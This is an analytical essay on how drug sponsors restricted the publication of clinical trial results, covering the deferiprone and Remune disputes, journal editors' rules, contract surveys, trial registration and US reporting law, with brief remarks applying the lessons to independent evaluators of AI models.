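The evidence supports Olivieri on deferiprone's loss of effect. Apotex's expert panel sided with the company in July 1996, but Mary Corey, one of its four members, later said the panel had not had up-to-date data. Another member, Beatrix Wonke, belonged to an English team that reached nearly the same conclusion as Olivieri in its own long-term study. Of the 17 patients whose livers the team tested after an average of 40 months on deferiprone, only two had iron below 7 milligrams per gram, and eight had more than 15.

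The evidence on scarring is weaker. In the 1998 paper, scarring had progressed in five of the 14 deferiprone patients whom Olivieri's team could assess, and in none of 12 patients on deferoxamine. With such small groups, a few different readings could have changed the result. The team itself told regulators in 1997 that the link was probable, not definite. A 2002 study in the journal *Blood* gives good reason to doubt the second warning. The pathologist Ian Wanless and colleagues compared earlier and later liver samples from 56 patients and found no evidence that deferiprone made scarring worse.

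European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999 for patients who could not take deferoxamine, and the FDA approved it in 2011 for patients whose existing treatment was not working well enough. These approvals support Apotex's view that some patients needed the drug, but they are weaker evidence against Olivieri's concerns about long-term use. In its 1998 applications, Apotex relied mainly on the one-year safety trial, which had not measured every patient's liver iron or examined their liver tissue at the start.

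Olivieri was entitled to give both warnings, even if the second was mistaken. She had tissue samples, a pathologist's reading and a plausible mechanism from animal research. Waiting for proof would have left patients on the drug for years without being told of a possible danger. A right to report only findings that later prove correct would be useless, since nobody knows which findings will do so when the warning is needed.

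### What it cost her, and the new contract rules

For more than two years neither the hospital nor the university gave Olivieri effective support, according to CAUT's inquiry. Aberman asked Apotex to stop threatening her, but the letters kept coming. The university had been seeking a large donation from Apotex since 1991, and in spring 1998 the two agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its affiliated hospitals. The prospective donation gave administrators a reason to avoid a fight with the company, though it is hard to know how much it influenced anyone's decisions.

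After the dispute became public in August 1998, the hospital commissioned a review by Arnold Naimark, a former president of the University of Manitoba. In December he concluded that Olivieri had failed to report the scarring risk to the ethics board. The inquiry disagreed because Apotex had ended the trials, so the patients were no longer research subjects and the board had no authority over their treatment. Ending the trials had also created the confusion behind the most damaging accusation against Olivieri, because the board's new chair mistakenly believed that one trial was continuing.

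On 6 January 1999 the hospital removed Olivieri as head of its programme for inherited blood disorders and ordered her and three colleagues not to discuss their concerns publicly. The removal also followed a long quarrel over money for sickle cell patients, so the drug dispute was probably not the only cause. Nineteen days later, after outside scientists, faculty associations and the university's president had intervened, the hospital restored her authority over patient care and research and withdrew the orders. It also agreed to pay her legal costs if Apotex sued her and the doctors' association would not cover them.

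In April 2000 the hospital referred new allegations about Olivieri's care of patients to Ontario's medical regulator. Two weeks earlier, the hospital and university had disciplined Koren for sending anonymous letters attacking her and her supporters. He had denied writing them until DNA evidence identified him. The 2001 inquiry found that the allegations against Olivieri were wrong, and Thompson, Baird and Downie (2002), in *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, record her exoneration after further proceedings. Miriam Shuchman's book *The Drug Trial* (2005) is much more critical of her than they are.

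Olivieri and her colleagues settled with the hospital and university in 2002. She had also sued Apotex for libel after its chairman told an American television programme that nobody had ever stopped her from speaking to patients. Apotex countersued for $10 million. She and Apotex settled in 2004, and an Ontario appeal court held in 2007 that the settlement was binding, but the dispute continued. CAUT's collection on the case includes a December 2008 article, *Apotex Inc. v Olivieri*.

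The contract rules changed sooner, in March 2001, when the University of Toronto announced that it and its teaching hospitals would prohibit clauses that could stop clinical investigators from disclosing risks. The dean of medicine said the new policy would probably have prevented the whole conflict. The university had earlier claimed that its old policy would not have allowed Olivieri's clause, but the inquiry found this was untrue.

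The inquiry wanted contracts to go further and state whom an investigator may warn: patients, other doctors using the treatment, ethics boards, regulators and the scientific community. It counted a treatment's failure to work as a risk, but accepted that companies could keep details such as a drug's chemical synthesis secret. It also recommended that ethics boards read the contracts and reject any study that had no plan for its patients in case the sponsor ended it early. The Toronto rule did not bind other institutions. The inquiry had seen recent contracts from elsewhere in Canada and from the United States with clauses even more restrictive than Olivieri's. Researchers had signed these contracts, and their institutions had approved them.

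## The Remune trial: a right to publish without the full data

Eight months after UCSF told Betty Dong that it would not defend her, it signed a contract for a trial of Remune, an experimental HIV treatment. As in Dong's case, the results were unfavorable to the sponsor. The sponsor, the Immune Response Corporation of California, demanded up to $10 million from the university and its investigator, James Kahn. This time UCSF supported its researcher, and *JAMA* published the paper on 1 November 2000 while the claim was still pending. According to the university, the contract gave the investigators the right to publish. But the company held the final data and would release them only if it could control what the investigators wrote.

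### A trial that found no benefit

Remune combined killed HIV with an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the response to a vaccine. The company hoped that, alongside standard drugs, it would help infected people's immune systems fight the virus. According to a UCSF announcement (2000), the trial enrolled 2,527 patients at 77 American medical centres. Half received Remune and half a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The main outcome was disease progression or death. The investigators also measured body weight, the amount of HIV in the blood (the viral load) and the number of CD4 cells, which are immune cells that fight infection.

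Kahn chaired the study, and Stephen Lagakos of Harvard was its statistician. An independent data monitoring committee checked the results as the trial ran. In May 1999, after the second of three planned checks, it reported no sign of a benefit and little chance that one would appear, and recommended stopping the trial five months early. The study's leaders and the company agreed, according to Kofol (2000), in *AIDS Team Publishes Article Despite Lawsuit*.

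Immune Response issued a press release that month. Kahn later said the release had announced an antiviral effect that his team's analyses showed to be insignificant. So the public could have known from May 1999 that the trial had stopped, but had only the company's version of the results for the next 18 months.

### How the company used the data

UCSF's *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000) reports that in January 2000 the company told the investigators it would not give them the final data set and that a consultant it had hired would do the analysis. The trial's protocol had assigned that work to the investigators. When they objected, the company offered them the data on the conditions that they include additional analyses it specified and that it approve all publications. The university called the second condition a veto, while Kahn described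 it to Kofol as a right to review manuscripts and thought its purpose was delay.

Kreeger reports in *When Corporations Pay for Research* that the company alleged the UCSF team had published confidential material without its consent. The university said its agreements with the company gave it the right to publish. The company's offer to provide data in exchange for the power to approve publications supports the university's reading, because a sponsor that already had that power would have had little reason to demand it.

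A consent clause like Dong's can stop an investigator from publishing a finished paper. Kahn was free to publish, on his university's reading of the contract, but the company could withhold so much data that he had too little evidence to write a paper. Sponsors also benefit from withholding data because they don't have to forbid anything and can present the whole dispute as a disagreement about analysis.

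Immune Response also refused to give Kahn the addresses of the investigators at the 77 sites, whom he wanted to consult about the draft. He could have written to the colleagues he knew, but he thought this would be unfair to the others. The company had prevented a review by all the investigators, but it then argued that nobody should have published the data until they had all had a chance to review and agree on a manuscript, as BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news* reported.

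The investigators sent the company a manuscript for comment on 4 July, received its comments on 8 August and returned a revised version, with some of its suggestions included, on 23 August. On 1 September the company began arbitration to block publication. The contract provided for private arbitration of disputes, according to *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (2001), a note by the law firm Wiggin and Dana.

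### The quarrel over 250 patients

The company wanted the paper to include its analysis of 250 patients who had given blood more often than the others. According to this analysis, viral load had fallen more steeply in those who received Remune. The investigators had analysed the same patients using the protocol's method and found no statistically significant difference in viral load, CD4 cells or body weight. They reported that result in the paper and left the company's analysis out. The company considered the omission scientific misconduct.

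A subgroup analysis looks for a drug's effect in one part of a trial's population, such as women or older patients. *Statistics in Medicine — Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials* (Wang, Lagakos and colleagues, 2007) explains how such analyses can mislead. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A single test of a useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

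If the researchers listed their ten tests in advance, a reader can allow for this. If they chose the test after looking at the data, which statisticians call a post hoc analysis, the reader doesn't know how many other comparisons they tried or whether they picked this one because it looked good. Published papers often don't make clear which analyses were planned. Wang and colleagues examined 59 trials with subgroup analyses that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in one year. In 40 of them, they could not tell whether the researchers had planned any of those analyses.

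The Remune dispute was less clear-cut than the textbook case. The company called the 250 patients a "prospective" subset, with some justification, because the protocol did specify an analysis for them. Frequent blood samples also show changes in viral load in more detail, which is a good reason to look closely at those patients. But according to Kahn, the company chose afterwards which time points to compare. He said the two groups differed at some points and not at others, so the answer depended on which points the analyst picked. Readings from the same patients at different times are not independent, so tests at ten time points would produce a false positive less often than the 40% in the example, but still more often than a single planned test.

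Kahn also told Reuters, in a report carried by HIV i-Base, that it made no sense to call a treatment beneficial in a subgroup when the whole population showed no benefit. That is too strong as a general rule, because a drug can help only some patients. But the 250 patients in this subgroup were distinguished by how often they had blood drawn, and that gives no medical reason for Remune to work better in them.

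The investigators could have printed the company's analysis and labeled it post hoc. Readers would have lost nothing, and the paper would have been harder to attack. But the company also wanted the result to appear under the investigators' names, with their apparent endorsement. It had the complete data and could have published its own analysis at any time.

Later trials gave the antiviral claim little support. Agouron, a Pfizer subsidiary and then the company's partner, had started a large trial to test whether adding Remune to standard drugs kept the virus under control for longer. Immune Response abandoned that trial in August 2001 after calculating that it was unlikely to succeed, according to BioCentury's *IMNR to halt Remune trial* (2001). A smaller Spanish trial failed but was declared a success later the same year after a new analysis, with a *p*-value of 0.034, as Huggett reported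 in *BioWorld Today*. That figure would be fair evidence from a planned test, but a second analysis of a failed trial raises the same doubt as the data from the 250 patients. Immune Response still told investors in its *Annual Report for Year Ending 12-31-02* that data from its studies suggested Remune might reduce the amount of HIV in the blood.

### Was the result negative or inconclusive?

John S. James, the editor of the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, made a stronger argument on the company's side. In *Bitter Publication Dispute on Remune Study*, he condemned the legal action but doubted that the trial could have detected a benefit. Its designers originally meant to compare deaths, but new HIV drugs, the protease inhibitors, cut deaths so sharply that the designers added AIDS-related illnesses to the main outcome. Even so, far fewer patients became ill than expected. According to a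 company press release that James quotes, 6% of patients a year were expected to develop an AIDS-defining illness or die, but the actual rate was 0.73%. In a trial of this size, that means about 18 patients a year instead of about 150. The published paper gives a higher rate of 1.8%, but the most common event it counted was oral thrush, a fairly mild infection.

With so few events, a trial can rule out a large benefit but could easily miss a small one. James therefore called the result inconclusive and objected to headlines saying the vaccine did not work. He was right about the headlines, and Kahn overstated the result in the same way when he said that the study "showed a product did not work". The evidence shows only that Remune produced no detectable benefit in patients, most of whom were already taking effective drugs.

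The company could have asked for that narrower wording in its August comments without withholding data. The narrower finding still mattered to patients. Kahn said that some people in the trial could have joined trials of other drugs if they had known that Remune had failed. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen wrote in a letter to *JAMA* that people were promoting Remune in Thailand as the only treatment for HIV patients (Lurie and Wolfe). This was a more serious danger, because anyone who followed that advice would have gone without drugs known to work.

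### Publishing with 95% of the events

The investigators already had the data that the monitoring committee had used, and they wrote their paper from it, with some updates from the summer of 1999. They lacked the records of the patients' final visits, but estimated that they had 95% of the confirmed cases of progression that the final database would contain.

Nobody outside the company could check that estimate, but if it was roughly right, the missing cases could hardly have changed the main result. Suppose the full database held 100 cases and the investigators had 95, with 48 in the Remune group and 47 in the placebo group. Even if all five missing cases were in the placebo group, the totals would be 48 and 52, which is far from a statistically significant difference.

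The investigators could report the main finding without the last 5% of the records, but they could not answer other questions as fully. Kahn said the missing records could have revealed more about side effects and about how patients responded to different combinations of HIV drugs. A rare side effect might show up in only a few patients, so those records could matter a great deal for safety.

The investigators were able to publish because an earlier copy of the data was outside the company's control before the dispute began. If the company had held the only copy, their right to publish would have been of very little use. An external evaluator of an AI model can easily end up in that position. If the tests run on the developer's computers and the transcripts stay there, the evaluator loses its evidence as soon as the developer ends its access. An evaluator that saves every answer as the model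 produces it is much less vulnerable in a dispute, provided the contract lets it keep the records afterwards.

### The damages claim and who paid for the defence

The company asked the arbitrators for $7 million to $10 million to cover the financial harm it said publication would cause. The claim named Kahn personally, along with the University of California's regents. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* dates the demand after publication, but Kofol places it in September and Kreeger even earlier, so Kahn and his colleagues most likely published knowing what it might cost them. Immune Response was also paying 35% of Kahn's salary.

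On the day the paper appeared, the company's shares fell 23%, cutting its market value by $39.4 million. BioCentury attributed the fall to news of the arbitration, announced the day before, though the paper must have contributed. If a sponsor can recover the losses that a truthful report causes, investigators face the greatest potential liability for the worst findings, which the public most needs to know about.

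The University of California responded with a counterclaim that asserted its right to publish, argued that the company had wrongfully withheld the final data, and asked for an order to hand them over. In September 2001, about a year after the arbitration began, the company withdrew its demand for money, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response drops UCSF suit* (2001). Because the proceedings were private, the public learned almost nothing else about them, as the philosopher Susan Haack complains in *Scientific secrecy and 'spin'* (2005). The withdrawal left no public ruling on how to read the contract that later investigators with similar clauses could rely on.

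UCSF had several reasons to be braver than in 1995. Its contract was better, and the sum at stake was far smaller than the losses Boots might have claimed over a $1.4 billion sale. The university had also learned from the publicity over Synthroid that backing down could damage its reputation. It is hard to say which reason mattered most, but Kahn needed the university's support whatever its motives, because even a weak claim is expensive to fight. If a $10 million claim has a one in ten chance of succeeding, the expected loss is $1 million before legal fees.

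The University of California could absorb that risk, and Olivieri had a doctors' defence association to cover hers. A small AI evaluator might have to close if it lost such a case. Before signing, it would need insurance, a legal defence fund, or a contract term in which the developer waives any claim for losses caused by accurate publication.

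## Medical journal rules and what trial contracts said afterwards

The disputes over Synthroid, deferiprone and Remune left later investigators without a legal precedent, and the editors of leading medical journals tried to supply a rule instead. In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its members would refuse papers from trials in which the sponsor could withhold publication. In 2004 it extended the refusal to trials that had not been entered in a public register before the first patient enrolled. Within months the registration rule changed what researchers did, but it is much harder to establish whether the 2001 rule changed what contracts said.

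### Why editors could influence contracts

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a small group of editors that has issued shared rules for manuscripts since 1978. Its members include *The Lancet*, *The BMJ*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It has influence because companies use favourable papers in these journals to market drugs and researchers build careers on them, though it cannot fine anyone or rewrite a contract. By 2002, more than 500 other journals had also adopted its rules, according to Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence*.

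When a company signs a contract with an investigator, neither side knows how the trial will turn out. A company that insists on a veto risks losing the chance to publish a favourable result in a leading journal, which is a real loss if it expects good news. After an unfavourable result, the threat of refusal has no effect on a company that wants the result kept quiet. The rule can therefore protect a negative finding only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to give up its veto before anyone knows the result.

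### The 2001 statement

The editors of eleven journals and an official of the medical database MEDLINE signed ICMJE's *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* in September 2001. They cited Drummond Rennie's editorial on Synthroid and the Remune paper as examples of the problem, and suspected that many more cases went unreported.

They blamed competition from contract research organisations (CROs), private firms that run trials for drug companies. In 2000, CROs received 60% of the industry's research grants in the United States, and universities received 40%. CROs were cheaper and less trouble. Academic investigators accepted contracts that gave them little say in the trial's design and no access to the raw data, because they knew the sponsor would otherwise find someone else.

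In response, the editors said they would routinely require authors to disclose their own role in the study and the sponsor's. Many of them would also ask the responsible author to sign a statement accepting full responsibility for the conduct of the trial and confirming that he or she had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. They would not review or publish work done under conditions that gave the sponsor "sole control of the data" or allowed it to withhold publication. A sponsor could still read the manuscript for a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, to give it time to apply for patents. The editors applied the same principle to government sponsors, who may also dislike results that contradict their policy.

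The formal requirements printed below the editorial were softer than the editorial itself. Under them, researchers "should not" sign contracts that limit their use of the data or their freedom to publish, and editors "may choose not to consider" a paper if a sponsor has claimed control over publication. Editors "should be encouraged" to look at contracts. Other journals adopted these requirements but not the editorial, which left them free to decide whether to refuse such papers.

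One defence of the softer wording is that it can protect investigators. James Kahn believed he had the right to publish the Remune results, but the company held the only complete set of data. An editor who applied the refusal strictly might have had to reject his paper, which reported an unfavourable result over the sponsor's objections. Rejection would have hurt Kahn and given the company what it wanted. Discretion lets an editor avoid this outcome, but it also lets a busy editor skip asking about the contract.

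### How the wording has changed

By April 2025 the rule covered more of what authors should do but was vaguer about what editors would do. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) told authors to avoid agreements, with commercial or non-profit sponsors, that interfere with their access to all the study's data or with their ability to analyse it and publish "independently when and where they choose". Journals could require authors to hand over the agreements in confidence. The passage no longer mentioned refusing a paper because of its contract.

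The sample attestation was the same as in the 2001 requirements. An author might have to sign a statement saying "I had full access to all of the data in this study" and taking responsibility for the integrity of the data and the accuracy of the analysis. The editors' 2001 editorial described a statement that also covered control of the decision to publish, but the sample leaves that out. Dong had all her data, so if Boots had approved her paper, she could have signed the sample truthfully while the company's veto was still in force. A separate requirement covers vetoes by having authors declare in the article any restrictions on submitting the report for publication. That resembles a notice right, though it benefits readers only if the paper is published.

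In January, ICMJE (2026) revised its guidance on sponsor agreements and academic freedom and added a section on authors' access to data, now part of *Clinical Trials*. Under the new section, all authors should be able to review the data behind the results. If academics write a paper with company employees, at least one academic should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. For sponsored research, this access "should be expressly provided for in any research agreements". The 2001 editorial had asked for such contracts, and the new section makes the request part of the formal rules. It addresses the weakness exposed by the Remune dispute, which was that researchers could have a right to publish without a right to the data.

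ICMJE acknowledges that it has no authority to monitor or enforce other journals' use of its recommendations. Until April 2025, it kept a public list of journals that said they followed the recommendations. It stopped partly because it had learned that many of the listed journals did not follow them.

### Did the contracts change?

The ideal study of the rule's effect would compare contracts from before and after September 2001, and include some from a field the rule did not affect. None of the main studies did this. Contracts are confidential, so the researchers questioned the officials who negotiate them, read trial protocols, or asked authors about their experience.

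Kevin Schulman and colleagues at Duke University published the first study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2002. They interviewed officials at 108 of the 122 American medical schools in the Association of American Medical Colleges. The median school had signed 103 contracts as a trial site in the previous year. Duke Health reports that at the median school, 1% of contracts for multicentre trials guaranteed authors access to all the data, and 40% addressed control over the text of the paper. Fewer than 1% guaranteed publication. At schools that coordinated whole trials, 50% of contracts guaranteed full access to the data.

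Most contracts gave investigators the data from their own site. Robert Califf, the senior author, pointed out that these data were of little use because one site in a large trial almost never has enough patients for a statistically significant result. Schulman said that institutions "feel almost powerless in these contracts", according to California Healthline's *Most Research Contracts Fail To Follow Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines, NEJM Study Finds*.

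The interviews ran from November 2001 to January 2002, two to four months after the editors' statement, so the schools must have signed most of the contracts before the statement existed. The study is therefore better read as a baseline, and it doesn't support newspaper reports that schools had largely ignored the new guidelines. A missing guarantee is also not the same as a ban, since a contract that doesn't mention publication may leave the investigator free to publish.

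Michelle Mello and colleagues asked more precise questions three years later, in a postal survey that 107 of 122 institutions answered. More than 85% of the administrators said their office would reject a clause that let the sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish, according to Psychiatry Online's *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005). They agreed much less about other forms of control:

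| Clause | Would allow | Would not allow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor may insert its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Sponsor may write the first draft | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Investigators may not share data with third parties after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

Immune Response had demanded the first of these from Kahn, and about a quarter of the institutions would have agreed to it in advance. In the previous year, 17% of administrators had dealt with at least one dispute over control of data or access to it.

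Croasdale (2005), in *Drug trial agreements called into question*, wrote that most institutions "no longer" let companies suppress negative results. Mello's team asked the question only once, so their survey cannot show a change. Many schools may have rejected such clauses before 2001. UCSF's policy already did in 1988, but Dong signed one anyway, which also shows that administrators' answers about their standards are weak evidence of what researchers sign. In a companion survey of researchers, a relatively large proportion were willing to accept clauses that gave sponsors considerable control over what was published.

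Mello and her colleagues also worried that sponsors could "forum shop" by taking their trials to more permissive institutions. They thought this would be difficult, since neither the volume of a school's research nor its dependence on industry money predicted how permissive it was. Robert Freedman, the incoming editor of the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, was more concerned about contract research organizations, which generally have no board of trustees to set a contracting policy. The journals' rule did not obviously address that problem, because it relied on researchers who wanted to publish.

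Danish researchers came closer to a comparison over time. *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) compared 44 trial protocols, which the ethics committees of Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994–95, with the trials' published papers. In 22 trials the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 protocols contained other obstacles, for example allowing the sponsor to demand new analyses if it disagreed with the investigators' analyses, or to plead that it could not afford the analyses. In 16 trials the sponsor could see the results as they accumulated, and in 16 more it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the papers mentioned the restrictions on publication.

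The team then read 44 protocols from 2004 and found similar constraints. If the 2001 statement had changed Danish contracts much, these protocols should have shown some sign of it, particularly as the editor of the Danish Medical Association's journal had signed the statement. But the samples were small, and the team had chosen them differently. The earlier sample included only published trials, according to the blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006). It therefore left out any trial whose sponsor had used its veto to block publication.

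Protocols are also an imperfect guide to contracts. In Relias Media's *Industry-sponsored studies may need more protections*, Schulman said that contracts govern research, "not the study protocols" that ethics boards approve. The protocol of Olivieri's first trial encouraged the investigators to publish, but her contract forbade it. The Danish figures may therefore understate how much control sponsors had.

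*Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) reports that the researchers turned to Denmark because they could not get access to protocols in Britain. After the results appeared, a national drug industry body publicly attacked the researchers and formally accused them of scientific misconduct, though Gornall describes the study as apparently uncontroversial.

In a later Danish study, published in *BMC Medical Ethics* in 2021, Asger Paludan-Müller and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain better documents for 42 trials, including protocols and publication agreements. The company owned all the data in 20 trials, and ownership was unclear from the documents in 16 more. Thirty of the 42 trials (71%) restricted publication, compared with 40 of 44 (91%) in the 1994–95 sample. The drop may be a real improvement, or it may come from differences in how the two teams chose trials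 and classified restrictions. None of the consent forms stated that the company could restrict publication of the results.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) has the largest sample, with 647 protocols that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of those (86%), the company could disapprove or at least review the manuscript, and 39 agreements imposed no constraint.

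The 86% figure does not measure how many investigators a company could silence, because it combines a veto, which ICMJE condemns, with a right to comment, which ICMJE accepts. The approval dates fall on both sides of September 2001, so a single figure for the whole period cannot show a change. Medical Xpress' *Industry-academia publication agreements include limits on publication of trial results* (2016) reports that half of the resulting papers appeared before 2008, so practice may have changed since then.

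The study is more informative about disclosure. Among 268 published trials whose agreement the researchers could read in the protocol, 197 papers, or 74%, did not mention it. The other 71 described it, and 52 of those descriptions matched the protocol. Statements in 37 of the papers suggested that the authors had unrestricted rights to publish, but 14 of those papers had at least one author who was an industry employee. Readers of these journals usually could not tell which investigators were free to publish, so even the free ones could not get full credit for their independence, as in the earlier calculation about secret contracts.

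Kristine Rasmussen and colleagues examined more recent practice in a 2018 paper in *The BMJ*. They studied 200 trials with academic authors and full industry funding, published in seven leading general medical journals. Company employees co-authored 87% of the papers. Companies took part in data analysis in 73% of the trials, and academic authors in only 40%. Most of the 80 lead academic authors who answered a survey found the collaboration beneficial, but three said the company had delayed publication and nine reported disagreements with it.

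Those answers suggest that open conflict is uncommon among trials that reach the best journals. They reveal almost nothing about suppression, because the sample was drawn from published papers, which leaves out suppressed trials, and 120 of the 200 authors did not reply. In most of these trials the academics had no reported part in the data analysis, although the attestation might require an academic author to vouch for its accuracy.

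The evidence suggests that by 2005 most American medical schools would refuse to let companies veto publication, though companies kept considerable control over data, analysis and drafting. The editors may have helped by giving university negotiators an outside rule to cite. But six months before the editors' statement, the University of Toronto had already responded to its own scandal by banning clauses that could stop investigators from disclosing risks, so at least some institutions would have changed without the editors.

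### A public list of trials

The second rule followed another scandal. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. That September, ICMJE's members announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if it had been publicly registered before enrolling patients. The rule applied to trials that began after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had to be registered by 13 September 2005.

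Researchers complied quickly. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran the US government's trial register, ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73%. Little else could explain so large an increase around the editors' deadline, which makes this stronger causal evidence than any survey of contracts provides.

The difference probably arises because editors can check registration more easily than contract terms. Looking up whether and when a trial was added to a public register takes a minute. To find out whether the sponsor had a veto, an editor must ask for the contract, get it, and understand how its definition of confidential information interacts with its publication clause. Authors also have an obvious reason to register, since leading journals may refuse to publish an unregistered trial, however good its results.

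The current rule requires trials to be registered by the time the first patient consents, with at least 24 items of information. ICMJE treats registration after the fact as useless for preventing selective publication. It also rejects registrations that the public cannot see. Companies testing medical devices in the United States can keep their entries hidden in a "lock box" until the device is approved, but must give up that option to publish in a member journal. Editors may make exceptions, but should do so rarely and explain them in print.

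A study of antidepressants shows what readers gain from a trial register. Companies must tell the FDA in advance about trials they intend to use in seeking approval, so the agency's files work like a private register. Erick Turner and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008) used these files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and the companies had published all but one of those. Of the 36 that the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials succeeded, while the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

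Without the FDA's files, readers would not have known that 23 trials were missing. With a public register, they could have drawn a strong conclusion from the missing results alone, because 22 of the 23 missing trials were negative or questionable. The earlier calculation about silence had to assume that a test took place, whereas a register records it. Nobody has to break a confidentiality agreement, because the trial is registered before there is a result to keep secret.

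Registering a trial does not change the investigator's contract. An investigator bound by a consent clause still cannot publish the results, explain why they are missing or answer a doctor's questions about them. But with a public register, other people know whom to ask. If Dong's trial had been on one, Knoll could hardly have told the FDA in 1995 that it knew of no such study.

### Fewer successes after 2000

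Registration also fixes the main outcome in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a favourable result. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (*PLOS ONE*, 2015) thought they saw this effect in 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 on. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. All 25 later trials were registered, and none of the earlier ones had been registered in advance.

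A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. For instance, ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which left new drugs less room to show a benefit. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first.

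Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations for the fall. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry co-funding made no difference to the chance of success. They also noted that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on an outcome other than the main one. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the data, many of these trials could have looked like successes. This is good circumstantial evidence that registration accounts for part of the fall, but how large a part is unknown.

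Registration probably led researchers to report the results of these trials more honestly. It did not bring suppressed results to light, because the trials were publicly funded and all of them were published. This evidence therefore has less to do with gag clauses.

Even that depends on somebody comparing the paper with the register. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2009) did so for 323 published trials and found that only 147 had registered a clearly stated main outcome before they ended. In 46 of those (31%), the paper's main outcome differed from the registered one. Where the team could tell which way the change went, it usually favoured a statistically significant result. Editors and reviewers could have looked up all of these entries, but evidently many did not.

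### The 2007 reporting law

Registration can reveal that a trial's results are missing, but it doesn't require the sponsor to publish them. In September 2007 Congress required both registration and results reporting in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The law covers most trials of drugs and devices under the FDA's authority, except the earliest small ones. Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. They can get more time to post results if the product is not yet approved. The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day (since raised for inflation), and government agencies can withhold grants.

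The law gets around gag clauses by requiring the sponsor to release the results. The sponsor can pass this duty to the investigator only if the investigator controls the data and has the right to publish, so whoever has the duty is able to carry it out. ICMJE removed one possible excuse for withholding results by agreeing that posting summary tables on a register does not count as prior publication.

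A less well-known provision requires whoever posts the results to state whether an agreement restricts the investigator from discussing or publishing them after the trial. The form on ClinicalTrials.gov has separate options for a review period of up to 60 days, one of up to 180 days, and any other restriction. The clause remains valid, but readers can see that it exists. Journals had asked authors for much the same information, but in Kasenda's sample authors seldom provided it.

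Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (*The Lancet*, 2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results under regulations in force since 2017. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and for 64% by the time of the study. The rate had not improved since July 2018. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that, of 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health with results due in 2019 and 2020, about half had missed the deadline and roughly a third had posted nothing.

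In DeVito's study, the odds of having complied were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for sponsors that were neither companies nor government agencies, such as universities. Large companies have staff whose job is to meet reporting deadlines, whereas a university researcher may have moved on to the next grant. In the antidepressant trials Turner studied, a missing paper almost always meant an unwelcome result. But when results are missing for more than a third of all trials, and many of the sponsors responsible have no product to protect, neglect is also a plausible explanation, so a reader can infer less from a missing result.

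The FDA had imposed no fines when DeVito and his colleagues published. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. The fines would also be small for a successful drug. Synthroid had 85% of a $600 million market, or about $1.4 million in sales a day, so a company in Boots's position could have paid $10,000 a day and lost less than 1% of that revenue. At the same rate, a university, which has the least reason to hide results, would owe $3.65 million over a year, more than most single trials could absorb.

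### Four ways to enforce openness

| Mechanism | What outsiders can check | Cost of breaking it | What happens to an unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation | Almost nothing, unless the editor asks for the contract | Embarrassment or retraction, if anyone finds out | Nothing, if nobody submits a paper |
| Refusal to publish | The contract, if the editor asks for it | No paper in that journal | It is safer only if the sponsor gave up its veto beforehand |
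| Public register | That the trial exists, when it began and its main outcome | No paper in a leading journal | Readers can see that it is missing |
| Legal duty with fines | Whether results are posted on time | Fines and lost grants, rarely imposed | The sponsor must post it, even if the investigator is gagged |

An attestation takes little effort and does some good, because a researcher who must sign a statement about the data has a reason to demand access to it when negotiating the contract. But it applies only to submitted papers, so it cannot help when a sponsor has already blocked a finding. An author who signs falsely also runs little risk while the contract stays confidential. Refusing to publish is a larger penalty, but journals would need to see the same confidential contract to know when to apply it.

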